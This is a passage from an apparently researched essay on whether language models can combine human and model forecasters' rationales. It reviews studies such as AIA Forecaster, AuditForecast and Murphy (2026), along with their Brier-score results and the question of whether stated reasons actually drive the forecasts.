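Critics could find the error because the paper's appendix printed the full question. The question also shows that the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, so a reader who sees only "28% slow progress" may think the experts were more sceptical than they were. The institute could also use the rationales to check how panelists had understood the question, since someone predicting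 a vote would probably give different reasons from someone estimating a chance.

The Wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, avoided the ambiguity. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. But the institute's post gives two definitions of AGI. The main text requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote requires it to outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel's median date of 2050 is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the panelists saw.

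The background figures given to experts can also change what a forecast means. The survey gave 2% as the current share of US work hours in which people used generative AI, and experts forecast that it would reach 18% by 2030. Researchers later revised their estimate of the current share, and the paper uses 4.1%, so the forecast now implies about fourfold growth instead of ninefold. The experts might have forecast a higher number if they had seen the revised figure.

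Resolution rules could matter even more for FrontierMath. The median expert expected a top score of 75% on Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2030. Under LEAP's rules, if the existing problems change, the institute will try to have models tested on the original April 2025 version. Epoch AI has since corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems. If the institute follows its rules, it will grade models against the uncorrected answers, and the errors could make a score of 75% impossible.

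## Experiments with language models that read and combine reasons

A language model could read all of the LEAP panel's rationales before issuing a forecast, which few people could do. In principle, it could therefore act as the supervisor in the *Tell Me Why* scheme.

Models now forecast well enough to make this plausible. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots:

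| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The latest gap is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

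In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says the human side of the comparison goes out of date between rounds. It also hasn't found that models equal its superforecasters in client work, though it admits that its sample is small. Finally, it cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026.

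A good forecaster may still be bad at using others' forecasts. A model can combine the probabilities and ignore the reasons, read the reasons before combining the forecasts, or discard the forecasts and make a new one from the individual pieces of evidence. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on other models' forecasts.

### Combining numbers only

Any method that uses rationales has to beat combining probabilities alone, which takes little compute. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and supplied information, into 16 groups with more than 1,000 ForecastBench questions in common. In each group, they set aside the best forecaster, paired up the others, and used separate data to learn how much weight to give each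 member of a pair.

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best forecaster, and in all 16 at least one came within 5% of the best forecaster's Brier score. A good pair therefore usually exists, but finding it is harder because each group had about 70 weaker pairs.

Adding more models didn't consistently help. The Metaculus bots are a more extreme case. The ten best almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

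### Reading the reasons first

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, has a supervisor much like the one in the theory. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe how it works:

1. Ten agents research the question separately. Each searches the news, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
2. A supervisor, which is also a language model, reads all ten and lists the points on which they disagree, such as the right base rate.
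3. The supervisor runs its own searches to settle those points.
4. It gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new probability only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the plain average.
5. A formula moves the result further from 50%.

The researchers compared this supervisor with simpler methods on a set of ForecastBench questions. Only the last row of the table includes the formula from step 5:

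| Method | Reads the reasoning? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the best of the ten forecasts | Yes | 0.1191 |
| One forecast chosen at random | No | 0.1182 |
| Model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | Yes | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | No | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and searches | Yes | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, moved away from 50% | No | 0.1076 |

Models that read the reasons without searching made worse forecasts than an average of the probabilities. Alur and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that they gave too much weight to outliers. Having the models pick a single forecast worked even less well, about the same as choosing one at random.

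The supervisor that could search beat the plain average by only 0.0015. That margin is very small, since the random choice's score differed by 0.0017 between two of the paper's comparisons (0.1182 and 0.1199). This difference is only a rough guide to the uncertainty, because a single forecast is noisier than an average. The formula, which ignores the reasons, improved on the average by 0.0064, about four times as much. The experiment also doesn't show whether reading the ten rationales helped the supervisor search, because no version of it searched again without reading them.

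In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tried a version of the supervisor on a different set of ForecastBench questions and couldn't reproduce this small gain. The supervisor did worse than a plain average, though the test was preliminary and the paper gives no figures for it.

An organiser can let models read each other's reasoning and revise their forecasts, as people do in a Delphi panel, instead of appointing a supervisor. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put models in groups of three to forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model forecast alone, read all three forecasts with their reasoning, and forecast again. The mixed groups had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the identical groups had three copies of the same model. In some groups every model got the same background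 information, and in others each got a different piece.

The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better:

| Group | Background information | Before reading | After reading | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
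| Identical | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, and identical groups got slightly worse, though that could be chance. The identical groups are a useful control because people in the Delphi experiments became more accurate just by forecasting a second time. The models in identical groups didn't, so the models in mixed groups probably gained something from each other. The evidence is modest because only one of the four results is significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for running four tests.

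It is also unclear whether the reasons caused the improvement, because the models received each other's probabilities along with the reasoning, and no group received the probabilities alone. A model that forecasts 20% might sensibly raise its forecast after receiving forecasts of 60% from two different models, even without their arguments.

### Does it help a model to read what people wrote?

For a panel such as LEAP, the most useful experiment would compare a model's accuracy when it is given the same people's forecasts with and without their rationales. There is little direct evidence of this kind.

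In a related test, Schneider and Schramm compared models' first forecasts when the models had none, some, or all of the background information on a question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced this information by condensing people's comments on Metaculus into three separate pieces per question. In the mixed groups, log loss was 0.038 lower with all of the information, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). In the identical groups, having all of it made almost no difference.

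Schneider and Schramm conclude that the information didn't help, but their test was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. The estimated gain of 0.038 is nearly twice the gain from reading other models' reasoning, and the margin of error includes both a gain of 0.11 and a loss of 0.04. The test also didn't compare human reasons with human forecasts, because the models received facts and arguments from the comments but no crowd forecast.

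The 2021 study of Good Judgment Open, whose models read forecasters' rationales, came closer to the right comparison, but it used older language technology. Neither study was specifically about AI questions. Bright Line Watch's archive can't be used for the experiment because its human experts gave no reasons. LEAP has the forecasts and rationales the experiment needs, from the same people and on questions about AI, some of which have resolved.

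### From separate evidence to a probability

When a model reads rationales and outputs a probability of 19%, nobody can see how it derived the number from the text. Several systems from 2026 make the model show this step as arithmetic.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditForecast, which starts with a base probability, taken from a standard formula if one exists. The model then lists factors that the formula leaves out and gives each an odds multiplier, above 1 if it favours Yes and below 1 if it favours No. It must check that each factor is really missing from the formula and that no two factors share an underlying cause. Multiplying the base odds by the multipliers gives the forecast.

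One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The overnight price was $296.71, and a typical daily move was about 1.5%. A standard model of share prices then puts the chance of closing above $300 at 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The system made three adjustments:

| Factor | Multiplier | Odds after it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | | 0.308 | 23.6% |
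| Stock index futures fell overnight | 0.85 | 0.262 | 20.8% |
| Shares passed $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once | 0.78 | 0.204 | 17.0% |
| Strong earnings and a $100 billion share buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 18.6% |

The shares closed below $300. Three research agents that explained their forecasts in ordinary prose had given probabilities of 43%, 45% and 75%. The multipliers are still matters of opinion, but a reader can see how much each one affects the forecast. Someone who would give the futures a multiplier of 0.95 instead of 0.85 would get 20.4%, a difference of less than two percentage points.

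With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, AuditForecast had better Brier scores than an ordinary agent that searches and then writes a forecast:

| Source of questions | Number | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX, a forecasting benchmark | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | |

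Much of the accuracy seems to come from the formulas. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980. The adjustments, which are the part most like a written rationale, improved the score only to 0.0938. In a small test on 37 events, multiplying the factors scored 0.0764, while letting the model weigh them in prose scored worse, at 0.0815.

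All the questions resolved within a week, and many were about share prices, for which finance has well-tested formulas. No comparable formula exists for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so the base probability would also be an opinion, and probably the one on which sceptics and worried experts differ most.

### Counting each source once

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the expert panel of the same name, breaks the forecast up further. The model rates how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible answer, without access to the other pieces or the running total. A fixed table converts these ratings into numbers, and Bayes' rule combines them with a prior.

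In one version of the table, strong support means the evidence has an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. Such evidence multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Starting from 23%, one item of strong support raises the probability to 63%, and two raise it to 91%.

If both items are news stories about the same report, 91% is far too high because the evidence overlaps. To avoid this error, the model names the source behind each item, and the system keeps only one item per source.

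On 60 test questions with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers measured how much this and other parts of the design contributed. All the methods had the same collection of evidence:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Separate items, no prior | 0.2808 |
| All the evidence in one prompt | 0.2689 |
| One prompt, with the prior added and two attempts averaged | 0.2497 |
| Separate items, duplicates kept | 0.2299 |
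| Separate items, one per source | 0.2057 |

Removing duplicates improved the score by 0.024, which is some of the most direct evidence so far that counting shared evidence only once improves forecasts. A cruder rule that kept one item per website scored worse, at 0.2144, presumably because it also discarded separate reports on the same site. The prior mattered even more. Without it, carefully assessing each item worked worse than reading everything at once.

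Across all 347 questions, the method improved accuracy for all five models tested, but improved the Brier score for only three. Fewer than half of the questions were forecasts. The rest were about facts that someone could already look up, such as which cathedral fits a list of clues. The gain came partly from the forecasts, though, since the Brier score on the forecasting questions among the 60 fell from 0.284 to 0.214.

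Murphy got the opposite result with a similar idea. A model rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. A formula turned the two ratings into a change in the odds, so ratings of 8 and 4, for instance, favoured Yes. On 80 ForecastBench questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with about 0.088 when the model revised its own probability after each search. The starting probabilities, without any evidence, scored 0.136.

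The comparison favored the formula, because Murphy chose its strength using the same 80 questions. Judging each batch separately, as Chen and colleagues do, barely improved on the starting probabilities. The ratings became more useful when the model also received a summary of earlier evidence, which would help it detect repetition.

The different baselines may explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues compared their method with a model that reads everything once and answers, while Murphy used a model that keeps running notes on the evidence for and against, the open questions and the current probability. On 400 questions, keeping these notes raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. A written record of the evidence may therefore help some models even when a formula for combining it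 doesn't.

### What happens to minority arguments

If one expert in fifty notices something the others missed, that expert's forecast will barely change the average, so the argument has to be kept in the text to have any influence.

In an example from Murphy's paper, five runs of the same model forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Only one run took into account that the site uses fixed map images, which somebody has to edit by hand, and it gave a probability of 28%. The average of the five was 57%, and the answer was No.

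A supervisor that read all five might have moved towards the fifth. But Alur and colleagues found that models that read without searching tend to give outliers too much weight, and most outliers don't come from the only person who checked the evidence. This is a good reason to let the supervisor search, so that it can check whether the maps really are fixed images instead of guessing from how convincing the claim sounds.

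Summaries can also lose information. Schneider and Schramm's method always aimed for three pieces of information per question, so it could easily leave out a fourth argument. Its summaries also don't show whether one person or twenty made a point. The researchers suspect that summarizing removed important nuance, but they tested only the resulting forecasts and didn't check which arguments the summaries had kept.

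Murphy's summaries cut search results to about 11% of their length without making the forecasts worse. This suggests that the summaries keep the main points, but it is weak evidence that they keep rare ones, because an argument that matters on one question in fifty hardly affects an average score. A better test would be to plant a sound argument in one rationale out of fifty and see how often the summary includes it.

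Rules for cleaning up evidence can also remove unusual items that matter. For some numerical questions, Chen and colleagues' system discards any figure more than four standard deviations from what past data suggest. This helped when it was forecasting Apple's highest share price on a particular day, because it discarded an analyst's long-term target of $190 that the model had mistaken for an estimate of that day's price. But suppose a benchmark's top score has stayed near 50% for months, with a standard deviation of two points. If a new model scored 75%, the system would discard a true report of that score because it was more than twelve standard deviations away, even though AI forecasters particularly need to know about such jumps.

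### Did the stated reasons produce the number?

A model can write a sensible rationale and give a sensible probability even if the rationale had little influence on the probability. People can do this too, but with a model, researchers can at least rerun the forecast with one of the reasons removed.

In Chen and colleagues' system, anyone can measure a reason's effect by deleting it and recalculating the forecast. In the Apple example, this shows that a recent price quote from the Nasdaq exchange lowered the forecast by 67 cents. When the reasons are in ordinary prose, the test needs many repetitions because a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same. The five runs on the WorldAtlas question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which would hide the effect of most single reasons.

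The arithmetic shows how the ratings produced the forecast, but not why the model gave those ratings. This is a bigger problem for AuditForecast because one model writes the whole report. If that model would have forecast 19% without the arithmetic, it could choose multipliers that produce 19%. Chen and colleagues make it harder for their model to fit its ratings to a forecast by hiding the running total whenever it rates an item.

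The WorldAtlas run that got the right answer shows the risk of taking a model's notes literally. Its recorded probability stayed at 65% for several steps while it searched and found little. It then submitted 28%, although its last step had turned up nothing new. Murphy thinks the model finally combined two concerns that were already present in what it had found. One step earlier, its notes and probability had given those concerns almost no weight.

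Cao and colleagues found a similar gap between the information a model reads and what it lists as factors in its forecasts. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad rise in share prices in April 2026, and the model's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but only about half of the forecasts for 22 April listed it as a factor. Another model reviewed the factors after the outcomes were known. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% had about the right size, and that most of the errors in size were exaggerations. Because the reviewer knew how prices had moved, these figures measure whether the reasons fitted events, not whether the model relied on them.

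Grading the written reasoning has the same limitation. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on prediction-market questions, gives every model the same news sources, which helps separate skill at using evidence from skill at finding it. Its organisers also grade models' reasoning on five dimensions. They can identify a poor argument this way, but they could still give full marks to a model that invented a good one after choosing its probability.

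Sometimes a model's stated reason isn't about the event. Alur and colleagues found that models often gave 95% when the outcome was already certain, with explanations such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". They think this caution is probably a habit from training. If so, the explanation reflects the habit and adds no evidence about the event.

The AIA Forecaster's last step corrects for this caution by multiplying the log-odds by about 1.73, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81% and one of 30% into 19%. The correction makes the forecasts more accurate, but the published number is no longer the one the reasoning supports. A reader who sees an argument for 70% beside a forecast of 81% might reasonably suspect a mistake, and the EQM that checks whether a probability fits its rationale might count it as one. The simplest remedy is to publish both numbers and list the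 correction as a separate step.
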